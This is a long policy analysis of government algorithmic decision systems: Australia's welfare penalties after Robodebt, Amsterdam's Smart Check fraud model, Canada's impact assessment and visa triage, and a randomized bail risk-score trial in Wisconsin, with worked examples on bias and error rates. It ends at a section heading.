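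The ban on unlawful automation would probably not have stopped Robodebt, because the scheme was already unlawful and DHS maintained that it was lawful. The ban on automating discretion might have worked better, since deciding whether a tax record proves a debt takes judgement. But DHS could have argued that dividing annual income by 26 involves no discretion. A requirement to publish test results before launch would have been harder to get around, because DHS would have had to explain the 95% figure.

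Parliament moved faster on compensation. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records that the bill supporting the second settlement passed in September, a week after its introduction. It exempts the payments from tax and from income tests, so they will not reduce anyone's benefits. About 125,000 people are to share the settlement's A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each. More than half of the recipients of the first settlement got less than A$300, according to Money magazine. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the new payments are due before the end of 2026.

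### Automated penalties return

Australia also automates penalties for people on unemployment benefits. Under the *targeted compliance framework*, those who miss requirements such as appointments or job applications can lose some or all of their payments. A mistaken penalty takes money from someone who may have no other income.

The government began suspending the most severe penalties more than two years ago because of faults in the computer system and failures to implement social security policy. Brookes (2026) reported in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* on 20 October that the penalties would resume the following week. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations said it was making "necessary IT changes" and improving guidance and training. Advocates for welfare recipients objected that the government had not shown how it had fixed the unfair and unlawful decisions.

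The advocates' demand is reasonable, because only checking the decisions can show whether the guidance and IT changes have made them accurate. The department could have officers independently investigate a random sample of proposed penalties before they take effect, contacting each person as DHS officers used to do, and publish the results. If the officers found no wrongful penalty in 300 cases, the rule of three would put the error rate below about 1%. The department would need to repeat the check after each major software change and suspend the penalties again if the error rate rose.

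## Amsterdam: a welfare screening model tested in a live pilot and dropped

Amsterdam spent years testing Smart Check, a machine-learning model meant to help choose which welfare applications to investigate. The city tried it on real applicants in 2023 and then dropped it. Australia, by contrast, launched Robodebt without properly checking whether the debts it calculated were correct.

Much of what outsiders know about the project comes from Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom that requested the city's code and documents in January 2023. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests and returned totals. The journalists therefore had to trust the city to some extent, and the city could not exactly reproduce a few of its own earlier results. Even so, this much outside scrutiny is unusual. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of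 a public employment agency, notes that there is little evidence on how public-sector AI systems behave once they are in use.

### What the city wanted to replace

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can send it to the investigations department. Investigators may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced, and payments may be delayed in the meantime.

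Caseworkers flagged about 7% of applicants for investigation. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of investigations found no wrongdoing. Out of 1,000 applicants, caseworkers would therefore send about 70 to investigators, who would find no wrongdoing in at least 35 cases.

The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of them, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the main aim as protecting people from debt, since anyone who receives too much welfare has to repay the excess. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million.

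Amsterdam officials had reason to be careful, because the Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after wrongly accusing nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm. Lighthouse Reports (2023) found that Rotterdam's welfare fraud model used 315 inputs, including age, gender and language skills.

### How Smart Check worked

Smart Check used 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnic background indirectly.

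The model was an *explainable boosting machine*. This type of model learns a separate curve for each input that shows how much each value raises or lowers the risk, then adds up the results (sometimes with terms for pairs of inputs). Staff can therefore see what contributed to a person's score. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* lists three human steps after a flag: one employee checked whether the flag made sense, a second investigated, and a third decided on the application. Staff could also send unflagged applications to investigators. Smart Check would therefore have turned a human process into a hybrid one. The city gave staff training and written instructions to guard against automation bias.

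The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of them were labeled "investigation worthy", a far higher share than among ordinary applicants.

### Bias in the first version

The city ran the first version of the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. Leaving out nationality and gender had not prevented these differences, because other inputs were correlated with them.

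The city then measured the same kind of bias in its caseworkers, which few organisations do. The caseworkers showed the opposite pattern, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others.

These comparisons all depend on what counts as biased. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
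| Share of the group wrongly flagged (*false positive share*) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among people who needed no investigation (*false positive rate*) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (*false discovery rate*) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures. It treated Dutch applicants worse on the fourth, because flags against them were more likely to be mistakes.

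The city chose to equalise the false positive share, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. The gap between the groups was about 30% on that measure and about 70% on the false positive rate. A non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would probably care more about the false positive rate, since it is the chance that the model flags someone like them.

The percentages also imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data were labeled "investigation worthy". According to these labels, the groups differed in their *base rate*, the share of applicants with something for an investigation to find.

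### Why two measures of fairness can conflict

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 applicants each. In group A, 200 applications need investigating, and in group B, 100 do. In both groups, a model flags half of the applications that need investigating and wrongly flags 10% of the others. The first two columns of the table show the result, and the third shows group B again with fewer wrong flags.

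| | Group A | Group B, same false positive rate | Group B, same false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong flags | 80 | 90 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 4.4% |
| False discovery rate | 44% | 64% | 44% |
| False positive share | 8% | 9% | 4% |

Innocent people face the same risk of being flagged in the first two columns, but a flag is much less reliable in group B. For flags to be equally reliable, the model could wrongly flag only 40 people in group B, and an innocent person in group A would then be more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in group B.

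In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of real problems the model catches and *f* its false positive rate, the false discovery rate is (1 − *b*)*f* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*). If *s* and *f* are the same in both groups but *b* differs, the false discovery rates differ too, unless the model makes no false positives. A model could equalize these rates by catching more of the real problems in group B, but in this example that would take about 113 correct flags there, and only 100 applications need investigating.

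An imperfect model can't make all the fairness measures equal across groups when base rates differ, but a more accurate model can narrow several of the gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the conflict when it writes that reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another. The city still had to decide which gap mattered most, and more data would not have settled that question.

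### Correcting the model

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Among cases labelled as worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse among the other cases. This weakened the link between nationality and the label, so inputs that stood in for nationality became less useful for predicting the label.

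In tests, the correction made the false positive share almost the same for Western and non-Western nationalities, and the model looked fairer than the caseworkers. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than they were.

The city did not try to correct other differences, and at least one got worse. The first version wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and reweighting widened the gap. The city had not checked for this. Correcting for one group changes how the model uses its inputs for everyone, so a fair test after reweighting has to include groups the correction was not meant to help.

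### Approval from reviewers, objections from recipients

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, did not. He argued that equal treatment of migrants overall would not ensure equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

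The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, also opposed the project and called for an end to it in March 2022. City staff had first presented the model to the council in late 2021. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the council objected that variables such as year of birth were discriminatory, that the city would process too much personal data to find a few irregularities, and that the city lacked transparency and democratic control over its algorithms. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at only about 3%.

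The city removed age and some other variables, but went ahead. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have accepted the model, because its members feared another scandal. The elected city council heard about the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was supposed to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a member, felt that the city was informing councillors instead of asking them.

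Just before the pilot, the city stated in its Algorithm Register entry that the model assessed applications better than a staff member and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The evidence for both claims came from tests.

### What happened in the pilot

The model screened nearly 1,600 applications in the spring and summer of 2023. It flagged more applications than caseworkers used to, although the city had built it to flag fewer. The share of flags that proved justified barely changed. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* concludes that the model was no more effective than the caseworkers.

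The bias had also changed direction:

| | More often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women; Dutch nationals |
| First version, in tests | Men; non-Dutch and non-Western nationals |
| Reweighted version, in tests | Almost no gap between Western and non-Western nationals |
| Reweighted version, in the pilot | Women, by 22%; Dutch nationals |

The city's own account is more favorable to the model. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. If the model flagged more people and was right about as often, the number of false positives must have risen, so the city may mean that their share fell slightly.

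A hypothetical example shows how both sides could have a point. If caseworkers flagged 7% of 1,600 applications, they would send 112 to investigators. If 45% of those flags were justified, investigators would find 50 problems and needlessly investigate 62 people. If the model flagged 200 applications with the same success rate, investigators would find 90 problems and needlessly investigate 110 people. The model would be better at finding problems, because people who flag more cases usually have to include weaker ones, which lowers their success rate. But it would fail at the city's main goal of investigating fewer innocent people.

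The comparison between the model and caseworkers was weak. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could compare the model only with the caseworkers' earlier results. The Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed the same applications, but this may refer to the employee who checked each flag. If so, that person had already seen the model's result. In a better design, a caseworker and the model would have screened every application separately, and investigators would not have known which of them had flagged it.

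The pilot was probably also too small to measure bias well. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 61 women and 50 men, which is 22% more women than men. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% fewer wrong flags for women to 75% more. The estimate would be more precise if the model flagged many more people.

De Koning wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Under the same assumptions, 5,000 applications would be just about enough to distinguish a 22% gap from chance, but only if nobody changed the model in the meantime.

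### Why the bias came back

Chance may explain part of the reversal, but there are other reasons why a bias that disappears in tests can return in use.

Reweighting corrects for the patterns in a particular set of cases. It might make a model give less weight to the number of addresses and more to assets. If complicated assets are more common among Dutch applicants the next year, the model will wrongly flag more of them, and the correction will have shifted the burden of wrongful flags from one group to the other.

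The training cases also differed from ordinary applications because they came from people the city had already chosen to investigate. If half the cases in a data set need investigating, a score of 0.56 can mean a 56% chance that a case needs it. If only 5% of applicants need investigating, the same evidence would imply a chance of about 6%, and a score would have to reach about 0.95 to mean a 50% chance. Lighthouse Reports also suspects that the threshold was too low, which would explain the excess flags. The city could easily have raised the threshold, but that might not have removed the gaps between groups.

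The labels were also a problem because they recorded what the city's staff had concluded, and the city admitted that deciding what was "investigation worthy" was partly subjective. Suppose 10% of applications in each of two groups contain a serious error. If investigators check the first group more closely and find 80% of its errors, but only 40% of the second group's, the records will show error rates of 8% and 4%. A model trained on these records will rate the first group as twice as risky, and testing it against similar records will seem to confirm this.

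The records also contain no results for people who weren't investigated, so they can't show which problems caseworkers missed. Both flaws also affect the fairness measures. The base rates of 47% and 60% in Lighthouse Reports' figures could reflect a real difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, a difference in whom caseworkers chose to investigate, or both.

The city could get better labels by investigating a random sample of applications, with two investigators judging each one separately. But if about 3% of applications are fraudulent, a sample of 1,000 would put around 970 people through an investigation for fraud they had not committed. Checking documents without home visits would be easier to justify but would miss some problems.

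### Two readings of the outcome

In early November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to stop using the model. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. The city council agreed the following April.

De Zwart and the Participation Council took the pilot as confirmation that the method can't be made fair enough for this use. De Zwart objects to judging people by patterns in other people's past behavior, especially people who depend on the outcome for their income. Checking every combination of characteristics is also impossible with a few thousand cases. He would prefer an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply, where a false positive might only mean that someone gets an unnecessary letter.

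El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023) take a different position. Their advice, *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, published by the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit, would allow risk profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions.

On the more favourable reading, the pilot succeeded because it stopped a weak system before it could do much harm. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, which is less than a quarter of the savings it had projected for a single year. IJmker points out that the money could have paid for staff to have more personal contact with residents. The pilot also harmed the people it wrongly sent to investigators. The city could have avoided much of this harm by running the model in the background while letting caseworkers' choices stand.

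The results fit the favourable reading better. They show that this version, with these training labels and this threshold, was not worth adopting, but not that every such model would fail, and some of the faults had known remedies. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, has pointed out that De Zwart's objection about hidden biases in small groups also applies to caseworkers. The objection is somewhat stronger against a model, because a model applies the same pattern to everyone. Still, the critics were right that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk.

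The city had better grounds for dropping the model than the one it gave, which was that it couldn't be certain the model didn't discriminate. No trial can establish that about any process, and the caseworkers would have failed the same test. The city could instead have set a non-inferiority margin, for example that the model's gap between any two groups must not exceed the caseworkers' gap by more than a tenth. In the pilot, the model erred in the same direction as the caseworkers, but without a proper comparison nobody can say which was more biased.

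Caseworkers again choose which applications to investigate, although the city's analysis found that they wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals more often. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, notes that nobody had tried to correct this systematically. Amsterdam has promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but has postponed it several times.

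## Canada: scoring an automated system before it decides visa applications

Unlike Amsterdam, which worked out for itself what checks its model needed, Canada's federal departments follow a common rule, the 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Before a department uses an automated system, it must fill in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers produce a score, which determines how much outside review, public notice and human involvement the system needs.

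The Treasury Board secretariat, which sets management rules for the federal government, runs the scheme. According to its *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers about 97 institutions. It does not cover the tax agency or the armed forces. The directive applies when a system assists or replaces human judgement at any point in a decision about a client, even if an officer makes the final decision. This includes systems that sort applications by complexity and pilots that affect real people. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt until the department changes them significantly.

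Systems that only automate calculations are also exempt. This exemption is better read as not covering Robodebt, because treating annual income divided by 26 as proof of a debt replaces an officer's judgement. But Robodebt's designers could have claimed the exemption by calling the division a calculation.

### From answers to a score

The questionnaire asks, among other things, how the system will assist or replace a human decision-maker, whether it can explain its outputs, what personal data it uses, and how long its effects last. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in its version of May 2026, gives these maximum scores for risk:

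| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The risk score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level, from I (little or no impact) to IV (very high). Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department is doing to reduce the risks. The department deducts 15% from its risk score only if it earns at least 80% of these points, or about 62.

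The deduction for mitigation can lower a system's level. A system with 95 risk points scores 56%, which is Level III. If it earns 62 points for mitigation, the deduction lowers its total to about 81 points, or 48%, which is Level II. A human must make the final decision at Level III but not at Level II.

Questions about data carry more points than questions about the impact on people. A system with the maximum score for impact, type of decision and algorithm, and zero in every other area, would have 75 points, or 44% of the maximum, which would put it at Level II. A system that harmful would probably score points in other areas too, but the total can still hide a very high score in the area that matters most.

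A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, but for the risk questions it means that the less a department knows about its system, the lower its risk score. It would be safer to give unknown risks the highest score until the department finds out.

### What each level requires

The main requirements in the 2023 text of Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* are:

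| Level | Score | Human involvement | Peer review | Notice to clients | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Not required | None | None | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Not required | At least one expert | Plain-language notice | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | A human makes the final decision | At least one expert | Notice plus published documentation | Head of the department |
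| IV | 76–100% | A human makes the final decision | At least two experts | Notice plus published documentation | Treasury Board |

At Level I, the department only has to publish a general explanation of common results. At higher levels, it must explain a refusal to the person concerned. At Levels III and IV, it also needs a plan for when the system is unavailable, which is a modest fallback. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has revised the directive since 2023, and its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) sets out changes from November 2024.

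A small difference in score can change the requirements for a system near the boundary between levels. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a system for managing the employment insurance workload scored 30 points, which put it at Level I, where neither peer review nor notice is required. On the current scale, it would have needed both if it had scored 14 points higher.

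### How the visa triage works

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) decides applications for visitor visas. An applicant must be *eligible*, which includes having enough money for the trip and being likely to leave afterwards. They must also be *admissible*, which depends on security and criminal checks.

IRCC began using software to sort applications from China and India in 2018, and extended it to all other countries in January 2022. The process works as follows:

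1. Rules written by experienced officers pick out complex applications and send them straight to an officer.
2. A model sorts the others into low, medium and high complexity.
3. The system finds the low-complexity applicants eligible without an officer's review.
4. An officer checks whether those applicants are admissible and makes the final decision. The officer can also overturn the finding of eligibility.
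5. Officers assess both eligibility and admissibility for everyone else.

The model is a *decision tree*, which splits past applications by one characteristic after another until each group contains mostly approvals or mostly refusals. Meurrens Law, in *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, describes how the software tries millions of combinations of characteristics and keeps those that reliably predict the outcome. An applicant who has visited Canada before may be in a group with mostly approvals. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) lists certain people whom IRCC approved for a visit in the past ten years as an example of routine applicants.

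This is a hybrid process, and the system cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal.

IRCC's descriptions of the system are not always consistent. Its *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, says the department doesn't use "intelligent automation", which it defines as using AI for learning and decision-making. But *Uses of technology across the department* says the visitor visa tool approves eligibility automatically, using rules from both officers and advanced analytics, and *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* says these analytics use machine learning.

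### The score and the safeguards

IRCC rated the visa system Level II (moderate impact). Another IRCC system, assessed in IRCC (2023), scored 52 points for risk and 35 for mitigation. The risk score is 31% of the current maximum, which is also Level II, and the mitigation score was too low to reduce it.

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) analyses the visa assessment in detail. IRCC rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the system automates only favourable decisions. IRCC also reported bias tests, audit trails and a log of officers' overrides of the system, but much of this material is not public.

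At Level II, the directive's rule on human involvement would have allowed IRCC to automate refusals too. IRCC chose to keep refusals with officers, which is probably the most important safeguard in the process. A later version of the system could drop that safeguard without breaking the rule, if it was still assessed at Level II.

Peer review is another safeguard, but the published review dates from 2018. The National Research Council, a federal research body, wrote it before the directive came out, and IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) acknowledges that it doesn't cover everything in the directive. The review also predates the model for applicants from outside China and India by more than three years.

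The reviewers praised the method as simple and clear, and endorsed retraining the models every three months. They also suggested trying more complex models, such as neural networks, but IRCC kept decision trees because they are easier to explain. According to Das and colleagues, the review mainly evaluated the modelling and not how officers make decisions, so it provides little evidence about how the models and officers work together.

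IRCC also sends a share of the applications the system would approve to officers for full review. This is a good check on wrongful approvals, particularly if the officers don't know which applications were selected for it. IRCC would learn much more if it published how often those officers disagree with the system, because outsiders could then compare the system's error rate with the officers' own.

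### What the published figures show

IRCC reported in 2022 that the system allowed officers to assess routine applications for eligibility 87% faster. This figure covers one step for one group of applicants. If the eligibility assessment took 20 days of a 60-day wait, cutting it by 87% would shorten the whole wait by only about 29%. IRCC spent about C$15 million on advanced analytics over five years, mostly on salaries, hardware and databases, but did not compare this spending with the value of the time saved.

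IRCC's *Management of Expired and Cancelled Visas* (2025) reports a 49% approval rate for visitor visas from January to August 2025. There were 889,000 approvals, which implies about 925,000 refusals. The rate doesn't separate applicants whom the system found eligible from the others, but it still provides some information about both groups.

Suppose the system finds 250 of every 1,000 applicants eligible and all of them get visas. The other 750 applicants would then account for 240 of the 490 approvals, an approval rate of 32%. IRCC tells applicants for visitor records, which let people already in Canada stay longer, that officers still approve most of the cases the system does not. This can't be true of visitor visas in 2025 unless officers refused more than half of the people the system had found eligible.

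### Automating only favourable decisions

When the system makes a mistake in an applicant's favour, it wrongly finds them eligible, but an officer still does the security checks and may notice the mistake. A mistaken refusal would do more harm to the applicant, who might miss a wedding or a birth. The design therefore limits the damage from any single software error.

It doesn't limit a common-cause failure to the same extent. A faulty rule could wrongly find thousands of people eligible before quality checks revealed the error. If the system instead stopped recognising routine applications, they would all go to officers. Nobody would be refused automatically, but everyone would wait longer.

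Applicants whom the system doesn't approve may be better or worse off than before, depending on how IRCC uses the time saved. Suppose ten officers assess eligibility, and routine applications take up two officers' time. If the system takes over those applications and all ten officers stay, the number of complex applications they can handle rises by 25%. If the department cuts three posts, the remaining seven officers can't keep up with work that used to occupy eight. In its 2026 briefing, IRCC says that its staffing reductions are not linked to AI tools, but reductions for any reason would leave less of the saved time for complex applications.

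Officers may also become suspicious of the remaining applications. In the example above, officers would approve 49% of applicants if they saw everyone, but only 32% of those left after the system removes the easy cases. An officer who sees mostly weak applications may start to expect a reason for refusal in each one. If this led officers to refuse one in twenty of the 240 people they should approve, 12 people would be wrongly refused visas. If the system wrongly approved 2% of its 250 cases, it would make five errors. IRCC's quality check is designed to find only the system's wrongful approvals.

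IRCC says it trains officers not to refuse an application just because the system didn't approve it. Officers don't see the system's rules or its analysis. However, an officer who receives an application for a full eligibility review can guess that the system didn't approve it. The quality check makes this guess less reliable, because the system would have approved some of those applications.

IRCC could measure the effect of sorting by randomly placing some complex applications in batches of routine ones and the rest in batches of only complex ones. If officers refused comparable applications more often in the all-complex batches, the sorting itself would be causing refusals. The test would take fairly little extra work, since the department already redirects some applications for review.

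### The critics' case and IRCC's answer

Critics argue that approving only some people automatically can still be discriminatory. Bellissimo (2022), in *Differential Outcomes in IRCC Decisions*, told a parliamentary committee that the model learns from the decisions of officers who may have been biased. He cited staff focus groups in which employees reported colleagues calling certain African countries "the dirty 30". If officers had often refused qualified applicants from one country, the model would classify fewer of that country's applicants as routine. More of them would then wait for an officer while similar applicants from elsewhere got a quick answer.

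An earlier refusal can also count against the same person again. Someone wrongly refused a visa five years ago has no record of approval, so the system may be less likely to treat their next application as routine.

In 2022, a parliamentary committee found that racial bias had contributed to low study permit approval rates for French-speaking African applicants, which had fallen as low as 27%. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports this finding and notes that nobody has done a comparable independent review of the triage system. The lack of a review is a reason to test the system for unequal results, but it isn't evidence that the old process was fairer.

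Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that applicants have no formal way to challenge how the system classified them. They often can't tell whether it played a part in the decision. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, another lawyer, pointed to internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each application, and argued that a high-risk flag leads them to look for reasons to refuse. But she has seen such flags in officers' notes only a handful of times in thousands of cases, so the notes don't show how common the problem is.

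IRCC replied that officers assess every application fairly regardless of country, and that refused applicants get written reasons and can ask the department to reconsider. It keeps the rules secret to prevent fraud. Meurrens Law reports that in *Luk v. Canada* (2024) the Federal Court held that using algorithms to process applications is not in itself unfair.

Keeping the rules secret is easy to defend, because applicants who knew them could tailor their applications, but that reason doesn't apply to most results. IRCC could publish approval rates and waiting times by nationality, for routine and complex applications, without telling anyone how to get into the routine group.

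Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit immigration forums to see how applicants understood the process. Posters compared bank balances and tried to work out how much money was enough. One wanted her parents to visit for the birth of her child and feared that another refusal would hurt their later chances. Only about 5% of the posts dealt specifically with visitor visas, and Reddit users are not a representative sample. The posts show that delays can do serious harm, but not whether the triage system lengthened or shortened them.

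IRCC's claim to automate only favourable decisions also leaves out the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, a separate tool for detecting fraud. It uses machine learning to find patterns in past misuse, and IRCC uses those patterns to choose applications for further verification. The officers who decide applications do not see the tool's output directly, and people check its flags in two steps. Although the tool can't refuse anyone, it can single people out for extra scrutiny, as Amsterdam's model did.

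### How good the instrument is

The assessment makes departments describe their systems in public and consider risks they might otherwise overlook. Without it, outsiders would know much less about the visa triage. IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023) counts seven published assessments by December 2023, and IRCC says it has published more than any other department.

However, departments answer the questions about their own systems. Only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a longer explanation, so readers often get a yes or no with nothing to check it against. Peer review helps, but the department chooses the reviewer. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* says the reviewer may be a vendor under contract. The department may also publish a summary instead of the full review.

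Compliance is uneven too. The Government of Canada's data portal dates the visa assessment to 21 January 2022, nearly four years after the system's launch in China. The system's early use was legal because the directive didn't yet apply to such a system. But the assessment came only three days before IRCC (2022) announced the extension to all countries, which left outsiders little time to object.

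Since 2018, IRCC has used Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that condenses applications for officers. IRCC still lists the tool's assessment as in progress. Chinook doesn't use AI or recommend decisions, but under the secretariat's guide, the directive covers tools that summarise client information for eligibility decisions. A summary that leaves out a key document could easily lead to a wrong refusal.

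The secretariat knows about some of these weaknesses. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* lists peer review, departments' reasons for automating and the timing of publication among the challenges. The team in charge calls the assessment a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*.

The most serious limitation is that the score doesn't compare the new process with the old one. Departments must give their reasons for automating and the performance they expect, but a system that halved wrongful refusals could get the same score as one that doubled them. Utah's memorandum on prescription renewals had no error rates either, but it did compare the AI system with the existing ways to get a refill.

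The score is useful for deciding how much scrutiny a system needs. To decide whether to adopt the system, a department would also need the old process's error rates, waiting times and costs. The directive already requires departments to publish information on whether their systems are effective and efficient. The secretariat could allow a comparison with the old process by requiring the same figures for the year before the system started.

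### The American and European rules

The United States sorts federal AI systems by category instead of by score. Since April 2025, a White House budget office memorandum, M-25-21, has set rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, write an impact assessment, monitor the results and offer a way to appeal. The assessment must cover expected benefits and costs, so it comes closer than Canada's to weighing whether to adopt the system. Agencies had a year to comply, and their chief AI officers can grant waivers.

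The EU's AI Act also works by category, and it lists helping authorities examine visa applications as a high-risk use. A system like Canada's would therefore probably count as high-risk there, although Canada rates it as moderate. Before first using most high-risk systems, public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights, including who will be affected, what harm could result, how people will oversee the system, and what happens if something goes wrong. They must then notify the supervising authority. This duty was originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules for such uses until as late as December 2027. Like Canada's questionnaire, the European assessment doesn't require an error rate for the process being replaced.

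## Bail decisions in Wisconsin: judge, judge with algorithm, and algorithm alone

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a new process against the old one, a comparison that Canada's questionnaire leaves out. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the judge could see a computer-generated risk score only in randomly selected cases. Researchers could therefore compare the judge's decisions with and without the score, and partly work out what would have happened if bail decisions had been based on the score alone.

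Soon after an arrest, an American court decides whether the person can go home until the case is over. In Dane County the main choice is between a *signature bond*, which costs the person nothing, and *cash bail*, which they must deposit with the court. Those who can't pay stay in jail. A court commissioner, called a judge in most of the research papers, makes the decision.

### The score and the trial

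The score is the Public Safety Assessment. The foundation Arnold Ventures paid for its development. The score uses the person's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race or sex. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violent crime.

Designers built the algorithm from past data, but a clerk could calculate its ratings on paper. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Imai, 2025) lists the points. For the risk of missing court, a pending charge adds one point, an earlier conviction adds one, and a single missed hearing in the past two years adds two. Someone with all three has four points, which gives a rating of 4. A second formula combines the ratings with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail, but the judge can ignore the recommendation.

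Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab ran the trial. In half of the hearings, the judge and the lawyers on both sides received the score and the recommendation, and in the other half nobody did. The researchers then recorded missed hearings, new crimes, new violent crimes, days in jail before the case ended, and measures of racial fairness.

The human process is a judge deciding alone, and the hybrid process is a judge deciding with the algorithm's score. No court based its decisions on the score alone, so the results for the AI-only process come only from calculation.

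### The outcomes that nobody sees

If the aim is to prevent new crimes, a false negative is a signature bond followed by a new crime. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have committed no crime on a signature bond. Researchers can count false negatives but not false positives, because once the judge sets cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done without it. This is the *selective labels problem*, in which the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. Amsterdam had the same problem with the applicants it never investigated.

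Even without cash bail, the people who got it might have behaved differently from people with the same score who didn't, because the judge also knows things that the score leaves out. For example, a defence lawyer may explain that the person has a job and a family nearby. If the judge releases high-scoring people mainly for reasons like these, those released will be safer than high-scoring people in general, and their records will make the whole group look safer than it is.

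### Comparing the judge with and without the score

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that random assignment solves part of the problem. Suppose there are 1,000 cases in each group:

| | Judge alone | Judge with score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 600 | 605 | +5 |
| Signature bond, new crime (false negatives) | 150 | 135 | −15 |
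| Cash bail | 250 | 260 | +10 |
| False positives, if 700 of the 1,000 would commit no crime on a signature bond | 100 | 95 | −5 |
| False positives, if 800 of the 1,000 would commit no crime on a signature bond | 200 | 195 | −5 |

The calculation has three steps:

1. The false negatives are on record. There are 15 fewer with the score.
2. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, apart from chance. The number of people who would commit no crime on a signature bond is therefore about the same in both, even though nobody knows what it is.
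3. Each of those people either got a signature bond or was a false positive. Since five more of them got a signature bond in the second group, there must be five fewer false positives.

The score therefore prevented 20 errors per 1,000 cases in this example. The last two rows show that this figure doesn't depend on the unknown number, so researchers can estimate how much the score changes the judge's error rate even though they can't determine the error rate itself.

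The method assumes that the score affects people's behaviour only through the judge's decision. This assumption would fail if, for instance, a judge warned someone that the computer had rated them as dangerous. The method also assumes that seeing scores in some cases doesn't change how the judge decides the others. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed only first arrests to make this second assumption more plausible.

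### What the data can say about the score alone

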